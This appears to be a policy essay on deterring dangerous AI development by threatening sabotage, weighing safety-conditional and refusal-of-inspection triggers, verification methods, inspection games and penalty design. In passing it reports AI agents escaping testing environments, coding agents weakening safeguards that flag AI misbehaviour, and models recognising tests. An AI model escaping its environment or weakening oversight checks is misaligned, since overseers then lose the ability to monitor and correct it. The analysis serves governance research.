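Under the third candidate, the threat applies when a project continues without a serious response after something has gone wrong. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint to threats of sabotage and expects superintelligence to arrive in "a thousand incremental steps". He also expects a long series of discrete incidents, including some in which AI models cause harm on their own. If both expectations are right, incidents would give a coercer clearer moments to react to than advances in capability would.

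There were already examples of unsafe conduct in 2026. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the state says the company's agents escaped their testing environments. It also describes an October report from OpenAI on two internal coding agents that weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

Outsiders often notice when an AI escapes, because it affects them, but they are much less likely to notice weakened safeguards inside a company unless the company tells them. The threat therefore has to be triggered by a project's failure to respond to incidents. If the incidents themselves triggered it, projects would have a reason to keep quiet about problems and even to stop looking for them.

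It is harder to judge whether a developer has failed to respond adequately to a warning. After a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI tightened its monitoring and restricted internet access. Its tally of work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, which it attributed to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of the incident. A coercer could hardly say that OpenAI had ignored the warning, but reasonable governments might disagree about whether it had done enough.

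### Whether the line has to be clear

Abecassis's strongest objection to MAIM is that it is vulnerable to what strategists call salami slicing, in which an aggressor takes something forbidden in steps too small to justify a war. He says deterrence already faces this problem in Ukraine and Taiwan, and he expects the same with AI because each new model speeds up AI research a little more than the last. On that view, a coercer watching OpenAI's success rate rise from 23% to 46% would never find a particular percentage at which to attack.

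Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence works by shaping a rival's sense of risk, and that a precise line is only one way to do so. A state can also be deliberately ambiguous, or keep talking to its rival about how it would respond to particular developments. If talking fails, it can use a small act of sabotage to signal that the rival has gone too far. As evidence, they point out that American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a devastating cyberattack, without saying exactly how devastating it would have to be, and that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

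The example shows that an ambiguous threat can coexist with good behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the threat caused that behaviour. States have other reasons not to black out a nuclear-armed state, including the fear of ordinary retaliation. Taking down a national grid is also a single dramatic act, so the example is a poor guide to salami slicing, which proceeds by small steps.

The exposure model suggests that both sides could be right, depending on how vague the line is. Suppose the project knows only that the standard lies somewhere between 6 and 18 months of safety work, with every value equally likely. Its best choice is to do all 18 months, because falling short would hurt it much more than the extra work. This moderate vagueness makes the project more careful than a clear standard would, which is the effect Hendrycks and Khoja count on. But if anything from 0 to 100 months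 seems equally likely, being safe from attack would take far too long, so the project rushes, doing a little over four months of safety work and hoping to finish first.

Slicing is also a smaller problem for some safety triggers than for recursion, because a project can increase its autonomy one percentage point at a time but either runs a scheduled test or misses it. The project can still make the tests slightly easier each time, and a coercer that had accepted the last version might find it awkward to object to the next.

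### Meeting the standard without becoming safer

Hendrycks and Khoja say that tax law is fragile because it relies on precise rules where other areas of law use vaguer standards. People can see from a precise rule exactly what they can get away with. AI projects under threat would also be tempted to get away with what they can, and any measure of safety that a coercer can check from outside is likely to leave something out.

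One way to cheat is to relabel other work as safety work. In the exposure model, a project that could do this perfectly would report 12 months of safety work but do only the 8.5 it prefers. Its accident risk would be 9%, the same as with no threat. Perfect faking therefore removes the threat's benefit but does not make the project rush, since the project still wants to avoid an accident for its own sake.

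Faking compliance also takes time and effort, and under a modest standard it saves the project very little time. If faking delayed the project by more than about a month, the project would do better to comply honestly with the 12-month standard. Under the 24-month standard, faking would still be worthwhile if it caused a delay of almost 11 months.

Honest compliance can be nearly as useless if the standard requires the wrong work. Suppose it requires 12 months of box-ticking checks that reduce risk only a quarter as much per month as ordinary safety work. The project would respond by cutting its ordinary safety work from 8.5 months to 5.5. If it finished, its accident risk would be 9%, the same as without the threat, because the checks would replace work it would have done anyway. The only benefit would come from delay, which would reduce the project's chance of finishing from 66% to 55%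 and its overall chance of causing an accident from 6.0% to 5.0%.

Required work makes the finished system safer only if it goes beyond what the project would have done anyway, which is a reason to be wary of measuring effort. OpenAI describes its tally of safety work as a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, not a full count of their time. The 77% rise may well reflect useful work, but a project that wanted to impress a coercer could produce a similar figure by moving people between teams.

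Judging results would be better, for instance by having outsiders test the finished system, though testing has the limits already described. A coercer could also copy a remedy from tax law, which is less purely rule-bound than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. American courts can deny a tax benefit to a transaction that follows the letter of the rules but has no real economic purpose. A coercer could likewise treat sham safety work as a violation even if it met every formal requirement. But the project would then depend on a rival government's opinion of its sincerity, and an honest project might not trust that opinion enough to comply.

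## Making the threat depend on refusing verification

A coercer that punishes unsafe conduct has to judge how another country's engineers do their work, while one that punishes refusal of verification mainly has to know whether the project let inspectors in. When verification relies on instruments or records, refusal might mean unplugging a sensor or withholding a log, which outsiders can usually notice too.

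Drink-driving laws work in a similar way. A police officer can't see how much alcohol is in a driver's blood, but can see the driver refuse a breath test. In Britain, a driver who refuses the test at the police station without a reasonable excuse faces much the same maximum penalties as one who fails it. American states typically suspend the licence of a driver who refuses, on the theory that anyone who drives has already agreed to be tested.

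A refusal trigger secures only access for inspectors, so the coercer still needs a safety standard. But inspectors could make a demanding standard easier to enforce. In the exposure model, the 24-month standard requires identifying 22% of violators, which inspectors inside the project might manage even if spies and satellites could not.

The project would also accept a long delay to avoid sabotage. Under the 12-month standard, inspection would have to delay it by about 42 months before defiance became the better choice. This calculation leaves out leaked secrets, which could hurt the project much more than delay.

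### The disclosure argument

Refusal may also be evidence that a project is dangerous. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why buyers should think poorly of a seller who could prove the quality of a product but chooses not to. A seller whose goods were better than buyers assumed would gain by proving it, so buyers can infer that a silent seller's goods are no better than they assumed.

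The same reasoning applies to inspection. Suppose there are three AI projects: a careful one with a 5% risk of causing an accident, a middling one with a 20% risk and a reckless one with a 50% risk. Each project knows its own risk. The coercer knows the three figures but not which project has which. The riskier the coercer believes a project is, the more likely it is to attack that project. Inspection is free and reveals a project's true risk.

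1. If all three refuse inspection, the coercer can only assume that each has the average risk, 25%. The careful project would do better to prove that its risk is 5%, so it accepts.
2. The coercer now knows that the careful project is not among the refusers, whose average risk is 35%. The middling project would rather be known for its true 20%, so it accepts too.
3. Only the reckless project is left. Refusing now identifies it as surely as an inspection would.

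With more projects, the process takes more steps but has the same result. If the argument holds, a coercer that attacks a project that refuses verification is attacking the most dangerous one, even without having seen inside it. Hendrycks and Khoja's suggestion that stonewalling could confirm hostile intent rests on similar reasoning.

### Why safe projects might refuse

Inspecting an AI project is slower and far more intrusive than a breath test, which takes a minute or so, costs the driver almost nothing and reveals little except alcohol. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that AI verification would mostly face the same obstacles as nuclear arms control: secrecy and security concerns, direct costs, and cultural and legal difficulties. The paper is fairly optimistic that states could overcome them, at least when verifying rules on AI development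 that needs a great deal of computing. But a perfectly safe project could refuse inspection for any of these reasons.

Suppose each of the three projects dislikes inspection as much as it would dislike seeming 18 percentage points riskier. If all three refuse at first, the careful project will still switch to accepting, because inspection lowers the coercer's estimate of its risk by 20 points. Accepting would then lower the estimate for the middling project by only 15 points, so it continues to refuse. The coercer can't tell the two remaining refusers apart, even though one is much more dangerous than the other.

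The outcome also depends on what the coercer assumes about projects that refuse verification. If it treated every refuser as the reckless project from the start, the middling project would accept, because accepting would gain it 30 points. Only the reckless project would then refuse, so the coercer's assumption would be correct.

**Careful projects can have secrets.** Suppose now that inspection is free for the other two projects, but the careful one's research is so valuable that it would rather seem 50 points riskier than let inspectors in. It could gain at most 45 points by accepting, so it always refuses. The middling project accepts, so the safest and the most dangerous projects are the two that refuse.

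Something like this could easily happen, since a careful project might also be careful about security. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, even those that have nothing to do with AI. Their draft treaty therefore allows sensitive sites to have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests a more speculative remedy, in which an AI system examines a project's code on site and reports only whether the project complies. Suspicion of a project that refuses inspection becomes more reasonable as inspections reveal less about anything except safety.

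**Projects do not know how safe they are.** If none of the three projects knows its own risk, the coercer learns nothing from a refusal and estimates a 25% risk for any project it hasn't inspected. If it attacks only projects it believes have a risk above 30%, a project that refuses won't be attacked, while one that accepts has a one in three chance of being found to be the reckless one, so all three would refuse. If it attacks any project it believes has a risk above 22%, refusing guarantees an attack and accepting gives a two in three chance of being spared, so all three would accept. AI projects may often be in this position, because developers are poor at predicting what their systems will do.

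Instead of relying on inference, a coercer could promise to attack every project that refuses inspection. A large enough penalty would persuade most projects to accept inspection despite their objections. But if the careful project with valuable secrets still refused, the coercer would have to sabotage the safest project of the three or show that it was bluffing. British law accepts physical inability as a reasonable excuse for not completing a breath test, but it is harder to think of an excuse for refusing AI inspection that a reckless project couldn't also claim.

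### Inspection games

Even if a project agrees to inspections, the coercer has to decide how often to inspect. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may be tempted to cheat. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir surveyed these games in *Inspection Games* (2002).

The table gives invented payoffs for a simple version. An inspection lowers the coercer's payoff by 1 and catches any violation in time to prevent harm. An undetected violation lowers the coercer's payoff by 10 and raises the project's by 2, while being caught lowers the project's payoff by 8.

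| | Project complies | Project violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Coercer inspects** | Coercer −1, project 0 | Coercer −1, project −8 |
| **Coercer does not inspect** | Coercer 0, project 0 | Coercer −10, project +2 |

Neither constant compliance nor constant inspection is stable. If the project always complied, the coercer would be wasting money on inspections and would stop, and then the project would do better to cheat. Constant inspection would make the project comply, again leaving the coercer with nothing to find.

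In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random. The coercer inspects 20% of the time, so the project expects the same payoff from cheating as from complying. The project cheats 10% of the time, so the coercer does equally well on average whether or not it inspects.

A harsher penalty would not reduce cheating here, because the rate of cheating depends only on the coercer's payoffs. If the project lost 18 when caught, the coercer would inspect only 10% of the time, and the project would still cheat 10% of the time.

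The coercer can do better by committing in advance, which Avenhaus and colleagues call inspector leadership. If it announces that it will inspect 25% of the time and keeps its word, the project's best response is always to comply. The coercer then loses an average of 0.25 a round, compared with 1 in the equilibrium. An agreement that fixes the inspection rate could therefore be worth more to a coercer than the freedom to inspect at will. Scher and colleagues go further, proposing that declared AI data centres accept continuous on-site monitoring.

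The game so far assumes that the project can't turn inspectors away. If the penalty for refusing were only 3, a cheating project would refuse whenever inspectors arrived, and the coercer would have to inspect more than 40% of the time, instead of 25%, to deter it. The penalty for refusing therefore has to be about as large as the penalty for being caught, which is presumably why British law treats drivers who refuse a test much like those who fail one.

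### The circularity objection

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis objects that the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* to use threats of sabotage to demand inspections is circular. To threaten an attack on any project that crosses a line, a coercer has to be able to see when a project crosses it. With advanced AI, the coercer may need inspections to see this, but the threat was supposed to secure those inspections.

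Triggering the threat on refusal avoids much of this objection, because the coercer can tell that a project has turned its inspectors away without seeing inside the project. It can demand access first, then use what the inspectors find to enforce a safety standard later. The objection is therefore much stronger against a threat triggered by intelligence recursion, which happens out of sight, than against one triggered by refusal.

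The coercer still needs to know where to send its inspectors. A state could open every site on the coercer's list and keep its most dangerous project somewhere else. Scher and colleagues measure the size of data centres in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. They think sites with more than 100,000 are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A refusal trigger would therefore work best while frontier AI still needs very large data centres.

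Refusal can also be ambiguous. A state might keep inspectors waiting while staff moved equipment, or show them only four of five halls. Iraq's partial cooperation with inspectors in the 1990s left outsiders arguing about what it meant. The draft treaty's 24-hour deadline for opening a suspected site helps a little. During the wait, officials from another member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. But the coercer might still have to decide whether a 30-hour delay justified sabotage.

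If a state refuses to let anyone see which of its data centres are doing dangerous work, a coercer may not know which ones to sabotage. Abecassis suggests that the coercer could instead threaten AI projects that aren't dangerous, or assets that have nothing to do with AI. The coercer can find these targets, and it would attack them because the state had refused to be transparent, so this remedy already contains a refusal trigger.

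Abecassis is wary of the idea himself. He says that it seems unprecedented, that states have reason to resist "this sort of blackmail", and that any transparency a coercer gained this way would need the utmost scrutiny. It would also replace denial with punishment, and he notes that strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts threats to non-AI assets on the top rung of its escalation ladder, alongside large-scale attacks on many data centres, so a coercer that needed such a threat to obtain its first inspection would be starting at the top.

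That makes the suggestion a poor first step between nuclear powers, at least if the threat is to bomb a port or black out a city. It looks more sensible if the other assets are things the coercer can withhold, such as trade or computer chips.

### How the MIRI draft treaty treats refusal

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deals with states that stay outside it or refuse verification mainly by withholding chips from them. A technical body runs the verification, and an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, oversees it.

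| What a state does | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Stays outside the treaty | Members normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them |
| Withholds data about a planned training run | The technical body may refuse to approve the run |
| Runs AI hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify | The hardware must stay off, and inspectors check that it does |
| Refuses a challenge inspection | The council may find a violation and then demand more monitoring, order the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force |
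| Withdraws | It must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger groups of AI chips |

The rule on unverifiable hardware avoids the circularity objection. Nobody has to prove that a data centre is doing something dangerous, because the owner loses the use of it until inspectors can confirm that it is not. Under a similar rule, factories must stop making AI chips if inspectors cannot track what they produce.

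A member may use force only on "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. Refusing a challenge inspection is not enough by itself. However, Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 as a precedent for using force, and that bombing followed Iraq's failure to comply with UN inspections.

A presumption in the draft's definitions partly closes this gap. If a project trains an AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission, members are to assume it is trying to build superintelligence. American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve medium-sized training runs in writing, so a state that kept them out and trained anyway would probably fall under the presumption. Its rivals would still need evidence of the training run, but they wouldn't have to show the resulting system was dangerous.

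The voting rules are a bigger weakness. A challenge inspection needs consensus on the council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. Either could still act alone if it had credible evidence of prohibited work. The council would review afterwards whether the attack was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026), but an attacker on the council would also have a vote in that review.

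Staying outside the agreement does not by itself make a state a target for force. The draft requires members to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop non-members from developing superintelligence, but MIRI explains that members need not themselves enforce the ban on non-members. In a separate essay on countries that stay out, MIRI says members could ban imports of AI services developed there, restrict supplies of raw materials and sabotage prohibited research. MIRI also proposes rewards for joining, including access to members' computing power for approved uses and help with the cost of monitoring.

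A state that withdraws must give up its larger groups of chips and can still face force if it works towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that such terms may not hold. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

These terms resemble the American approach to breath tests more than the British one, because the main penalty for refusing is losing the use of something that others consider dangerous without supervision. They also depend on who controls the chip supply. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and non-members' existing chips would wear out and become obsolete. But if China or the United States refused, it would already have large numbers of chips, and the other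 country could not disable them by refusing to sell it more. In that case, which is the main concern behind MAIM, a coercer would still need to back its demand for inspection with a threat of sabotage.

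## Inspection as a way out and what it reveals

To clear a threatened project, inspectors would have to find out how much computing it uses, what it uses the computing for, and whether its safety work is adequate. They could not learn the last two just by measuring the amount of computing.

Inspectors can measure computing much better than they can judge safety, which is awkward for a threat that depends mainly on safety.

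### How much computing a project uses

Under a safety-conditional threat, a project isn't punished just for using a lot of computing power. But inspectors who have seen only part of a project can't confirm that the rest is safe.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the inspectors' task into three parts. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the project says it is, that nothing else is running at the sites they know about, and that there are no other large sites. A cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. If inspectors had a 90% chance of spotting a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, a cheat would build a hidden site. In the exposure model, a 20% chance of detection would be more than enough to enforce the 12-month safety standard but slightly too low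 for the 24-month one.

At known sites, power meters and other sensors could show roughly how much computing the chips had done, and inspectors could check whether the declared work added up to that total. Engineers still have to design suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, and work out how much power a declared job should draw.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge in verifying limits on AI research. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known technique could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a hidden team would probably want a big cluster eventually. Inspectors who reviewed the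 training code at big clusters might then notice undeclared methods.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding covert projects. America's financial regulator already pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could copy this and offer asylum to whistleblowers' families. However, once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project will need chips but very few people, so there may be hardly anyone to inform on it.

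### What the computing is for

A coercer also needs to know whether a cluster is training a new model or running an existing one (inference). The two tend to produce different patterns of power use and network traffic. According to MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), these patterns would probably not reveal training by a determined state, which could run its chips less efficiently so that training looked like inference, though training might then take twice as long.

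That delay might not stop a state from evading a ban, but it makes evading a safety standard less attractive. If the disguise doubled the 12 months of capability work in the exposure model, the project's chance of a safe finish would be 0.47 even if nobody caught it, compared with 0.59 if it complied honestly with the 12-month standard. But the state could avoid the delay by spending money on twice as many chips.

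A stronger method is to keep records that inspectors can test later. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, describe a scheme that would work roughly like this:

1. Equipment at the project's data centre makes a cryptographic commitment to the data and code in use. This is a short string that reveals nothing about the data but will show if anyone later changes it.
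2. The project sends the original data to a neutral data centre, which both states have helped to build and guard.
3. The neutral centre confirms that the data match the commitment, then tests whether the work followed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the neutral centre.

Two 2026 papers address parts of such schemes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* sketches a device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Another difficulty is that running the same AI job twice can give slightly different outputs. A cheat could blame any mismatch on this variation or hide messages in it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* shows that an inspector who knows the right settings can predict the output exactly, even across several generations of Nvidia chips. The result applies to inference, not training.

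Chips could also provide evidence of what they run. Some already have "confidential computing" features, which let outsiders confirm what program is running without seeing its data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that Nvidia's version is better suited to limited checks on a single chip than to verifying an entire frontier training run.

In 2025, Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after a few years of serious work. Baker and colleagues warn that cheats can probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could provide some assurance much sooner.

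Work on verification is still at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post from the summer of 2026, describes a pilot that re-runs computations on one rack of Nvidia chips, which is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. The post also reports that a startup, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in sounding optimistic.

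### Whether the safety work is adequate

Even perfect verification would show only that a project had followed the rules. Inspectors might confirm that a model scored below an agreed limit on a test of weapons knowledge, but somebody would still have to show that the test measured the danger. Baker and colleagues treat choosing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

Scher notes that nobody can currently determine the upper limit of what a model can do. Because models increasingly recognise tests, Scher treats an unexpected result as a reason to investigate further, not as definitive evidence. A good score from a project under threat would deserve particular suspicion, since the project has a strong incentive to get one.

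Inspectors can more easily check what the staff did, including whether they stopped work when the rules required it. Scher suggests stationing full-time auditors at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident auditor might notice managers rushing the testers, which a power meter can't detect. But engineers know far more about what makes a reactor safe than anyone knows about what makes advanced AI safe.

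The tests themselves can cause distrust. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep parts of their tests secret, because developers could otherwise train models to pass them. But a project would be nervous about running a rival's secret code on its best model. The neutral data centre could help by hiding the test from the project and the model from the rival. States could also use "meta-evaluations", which check that a secret test does only what its owner says, though these may never be perfect.

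In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a 2026 article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong prefers tests that third parties can repeat, along with cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. Repeatable tests are easier for a foreign government to trust, but if the questions are public, developers can also train models for them more easily.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics from the United States, China and elsewhere, considers how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that states can check. States might be able to check the claim "The project ran these 40 tests on this model in March", but not "This model is safe". Inspection could therefore enforce a schedule of safety work, though it could not prevent a project from treating that work as a formality.

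### What inspection gives away

Arms races are expensive, so rivals could often gain by agreeing to build fewer weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why they seldom do. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but monitoring can also show how to defeat the side that allows it. If one state needs to see more than the other can safely show, they can't make a deal, even if both would have kept it.

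One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had reason to fear that weapons inspectors would learn things that could help its enemies, and in 1999 American officials admitted that US spies had worked undercover in the United Nations inspection teams.

The problem is worse when the demand for inspection comes with a threat of sabotage. Most arms inspectors work for states or bodies that have not threatened the site they visit, but here the coercer has already said that it might attack. Inspectors checking safety at a data centre could also learn which machines matter most, who looks after them and how well the site is protected. Even if the project passed the inspection, the coercer could use this information to sabotage it later, and the project would have only the coercer's assurance that it won't.

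The exposure model gives an idea of how much leakage a project might accept. A project that refuses inspection faces a combined hazard from rivals and sabotage of 7% a month, compared with 2% for one that complies if inspection leaks nothing. Under the 12-month standard, complying is still the better choice if the hazard with leaks stays below about 5.5%. Under the 24-month standard, the limit is about 3.8%, because the project has to survive for longer. A project may therefore accept some leakage, but a coercer that asks for more safety work has to be more careful with what its inspectors learn.

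Delaney suggests that people who prefer mutual deterrence to an American race for superintelligence might want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see more of what the companies were doing, and could disrupt dangerous work with cyberattacks instead of missiles. But weaker security would also help thieves and other states steal or damage the project.

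Hiding the site would cause the opposite problem. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could verify and monitor while the owner moved them to undisclosed locations. That might reassure an army worried about air strikes. But a safety-conditional threat works only if the project stays somewhat vulnerable. A coercer that did not know where the containers were could not easily attack them, so its threat would give the project less reason to comply.

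### The dead zone and the AI cartel

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the conflict between transparency and security rules out traditional arms control for AI. They place AI in a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look almost identical and the technology is used throughout both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look closely to tell the uses apart, and they learn a great deal else in the process.

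Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI because it is more isolated. An inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who visits a power station learns little about the host country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe expect that inspecting a general-purpose AI model would reveal its algorithms, training data and how its owner uses it. They therefore consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

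One proposed alternative is an AI cartel, a group of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to recognise. Members could put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run the systems on distinctive hardware or develop them on isolated networks. They would share military AI only with countries that followed the same rules. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets.

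Vaynman and Volpe offer a Cold War precedent. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. Outsiders could then tell the two apart, although that was not the reason for the change.

The cartel would do little for a safety-conditional threat. Developers can lose control of a civilian model as easily as a military one, and a watermark doesn't show how carefully a system was built. Vaynman and Volpe also say that the cartel would work only if cheating brought a small and short-lived advantage. If the first state to build AGI could eliminate its rivals, the temptation to cheat would be too great. Supporters of MAIM fear that kind of advantage, so the cartel is least likely to work where states have most reason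 to threaten sabotage.

The dead zone is a weaker objection to inspecting the safety of a few very large AI projects. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, but still think states could learn to verify compliance with data-centre rules. They disagree with Vaynman and Volpe largely about whether a computer can check sensitive code without showing it to anyone. Their views on weapons are closer, as they expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort. A safety-conditional threat could exclude weapons, but if an army took over the AI project, inspectors would again have to examine military secrets.

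### Ways to reveal less

Each of the main proposals for protecting secrets during inspection asks both sides to trust something else instead.

| Remedy | What the project must trust | What the coercer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| An AI inspector that reports only a verdict | It will not smuggle out secrets or invent violations | It can recognise a violation, and the project has shown it the real code |
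| Inspectors from a third country or international body | They will keep what they see to themselves | They are competent, and the project has not bribed or fooled them |
| A neutral data centre that checks records | Its builders and guards cannot read the records | The records are genuine and complete |
| A device that records traffic leaving the site | It passes on only what the agreement allows | The site has no other connection to the outside |

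**AI inspectors.** *Superintelligence Strategy* argues for AI inspectors because human inspectors might learn or leak sensitive information by accident. Scher sees two difficulties with a similar idea, having AI review a project's code. Outsiders would have to confirm that the review happened every time it should, and that the reviewing AI was competent, hard to trick and not trying to undermine the inspection. The coercer would thus have to trust one advanced AI's assessment of whether another was under control.

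False alarms would also be a problem. If a project changed its code 500 times a day and the AI inspector wrongly objected to one change in a thousand, it would report a false violation every two days on average. No sensible government would order sabotage on the basis of such a report, so people would have to examine the disputed code, and each examination would reveal some of the information the AI inspector was supposed to protect.

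**Third-party inspectors** would replace the coercer's own staff at the site, although the spies in Iraq show that a neutral employer doesn't guarantee neutral inspectors. Neutral inspectors with the right knowledge may also be scarce. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people work at the frontier of AI, and many of them presumably work for the projects that would need inspecting. Governments may also be reluctant to request inspections. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

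**Limits on what leaves the site** depend heavily on hardware. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it, so a state could never be sure that a rival's monitoring chip had no hidden function. They see more promise in separate devices with simpler chips, which the two sides could make together. In Amodo's version, the parties agree on a short list of claims to check, and the project keeps its model weights, training data and unrelated infrastructure details private.

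But these methods protect code better than they protect physical facilities. The schemes that Harack and colleagues describe assume that both sides inspect all the relevant hardware and then monitor it continuously, so that nobody can tamper with it. A project might keep all its code secret and still have to let a rival's engineers examine its equipment. That may be tolerable to a company worried about theft, but less so to a project worried about sabotage.

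### Undisclosed models and American auditors

Inspectors would also need access to models that the public has never seen. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November that the two companies had internal models much stronger than their public ones, and that many employees doubted the companies could ever release the internal models safely. A rival that judged American AI by its public products would therefore underestimate it.

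The report also undermines an assumption behind the cartel proposal. Vaynman and Volpe expected breakthroughs towards AGI to be fairly visible, because companies have commercial reasons to publicise them. Still, Mills had more than two dozen sources, which supports Scher's view that a project's staff are among the best ways to learn what it is doing.

If a company keeps a dangerous model off the market, a foreign government could see this as caution, or it could suspect the company of using the model privately to get further ahead. Without inspection, a rival government has little way of knowing which is true, and a frightened one may assume the worst.

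Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should look for.

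Domestic auditors could be useful to a foreign rival indirectly. They can examine internal models without handing trade secrets to another country. They may also lead companies to routinely keep orderly records of tests and incidents, which foreign inspectors could later check. If the auditors make companies more careful, everyone is a little safer, whether or not the rival believes it.

But an audit gives a rival little reason to call off an attack. The company hires the auditor, the agreement is voluntary, and neither the company nor the US government has much reason to tell Beijing about serious failings. A United Nations brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), warns that developers' own reports do not replace external oversight. *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, a September 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls for enforceable standards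 and independent oversight rather than voluntary commitments alone. Even that might not satisfy China, because an auditor can be independent of OpenAI and still answer to American law. Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese auditor. The commitments also cover only six companies, so they would reveal nothing about a secret government project.

Each government could make its audits more convincing by letting the other help choose the auditors or select some of the results for checking. They could negotiate this in the AI safety talks that followed the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, although Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns over access, verification and security could easily disrupt those talks. Chinese officials would probably learn more from picking 20 test results at random and having a neutral data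 centre repeat the tests than from a favourable audit report signed in Washington.

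## Setting the size and timing of the penalty

When inspectors find that a project has broken the safety standard, the coercer has to decide how severely to penalize it and how soon. A project will try to anticipate both decisions, so a penalty of the wrong size or at the wrong time can make it behave worse, even if the coercer has chosen the trigger well.

### Marginal deterrence

The economist George Stigler points out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974; first published in 1970) that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. The harsh penalty may deter some people from stealing, but it gives those who do steal no reason to steal less. A penalty schedule provides marginal deterrence if a worse offence brings a worse penalty. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the political scientist Reid Pauly applies the idea to coercion and notes that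 if robbery carried the death penalty, more robbers might murder their victims.

Suppose skipping one round of safety tests would save an AI project one month, and dropping all its safety work would save six. The coercer discovers either violation half the time and responds with sabotage that delays the project. The table shows how many months the project would gain or lose on average.

| | 14-month delay for either violation | 3-month delay for skipping tests, 14 for dropping safety work |
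|---|---|---|
| Works carefully | 0 | 0 |
| Skips one round of tests | −6 | −0.5 |
| Drops all safety work | −1 | −1 |

A project with a clean record does best by being careful under either schedule. But suppose it has already skipped a round of tests, perhaps because a manager misread the rules. If both violations bring the same penalty, it now does better to drop the rest of its safety work, because that saves five more months with no added penalty. Under the graded schedule, dropping that work would leave it worse off.

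The smaller penalty has to fall within a fairly narrow range here, a delay of two to four months. A shorter delay would make skipping tests worthwhile, and a longer one would remove the reason to stop there.

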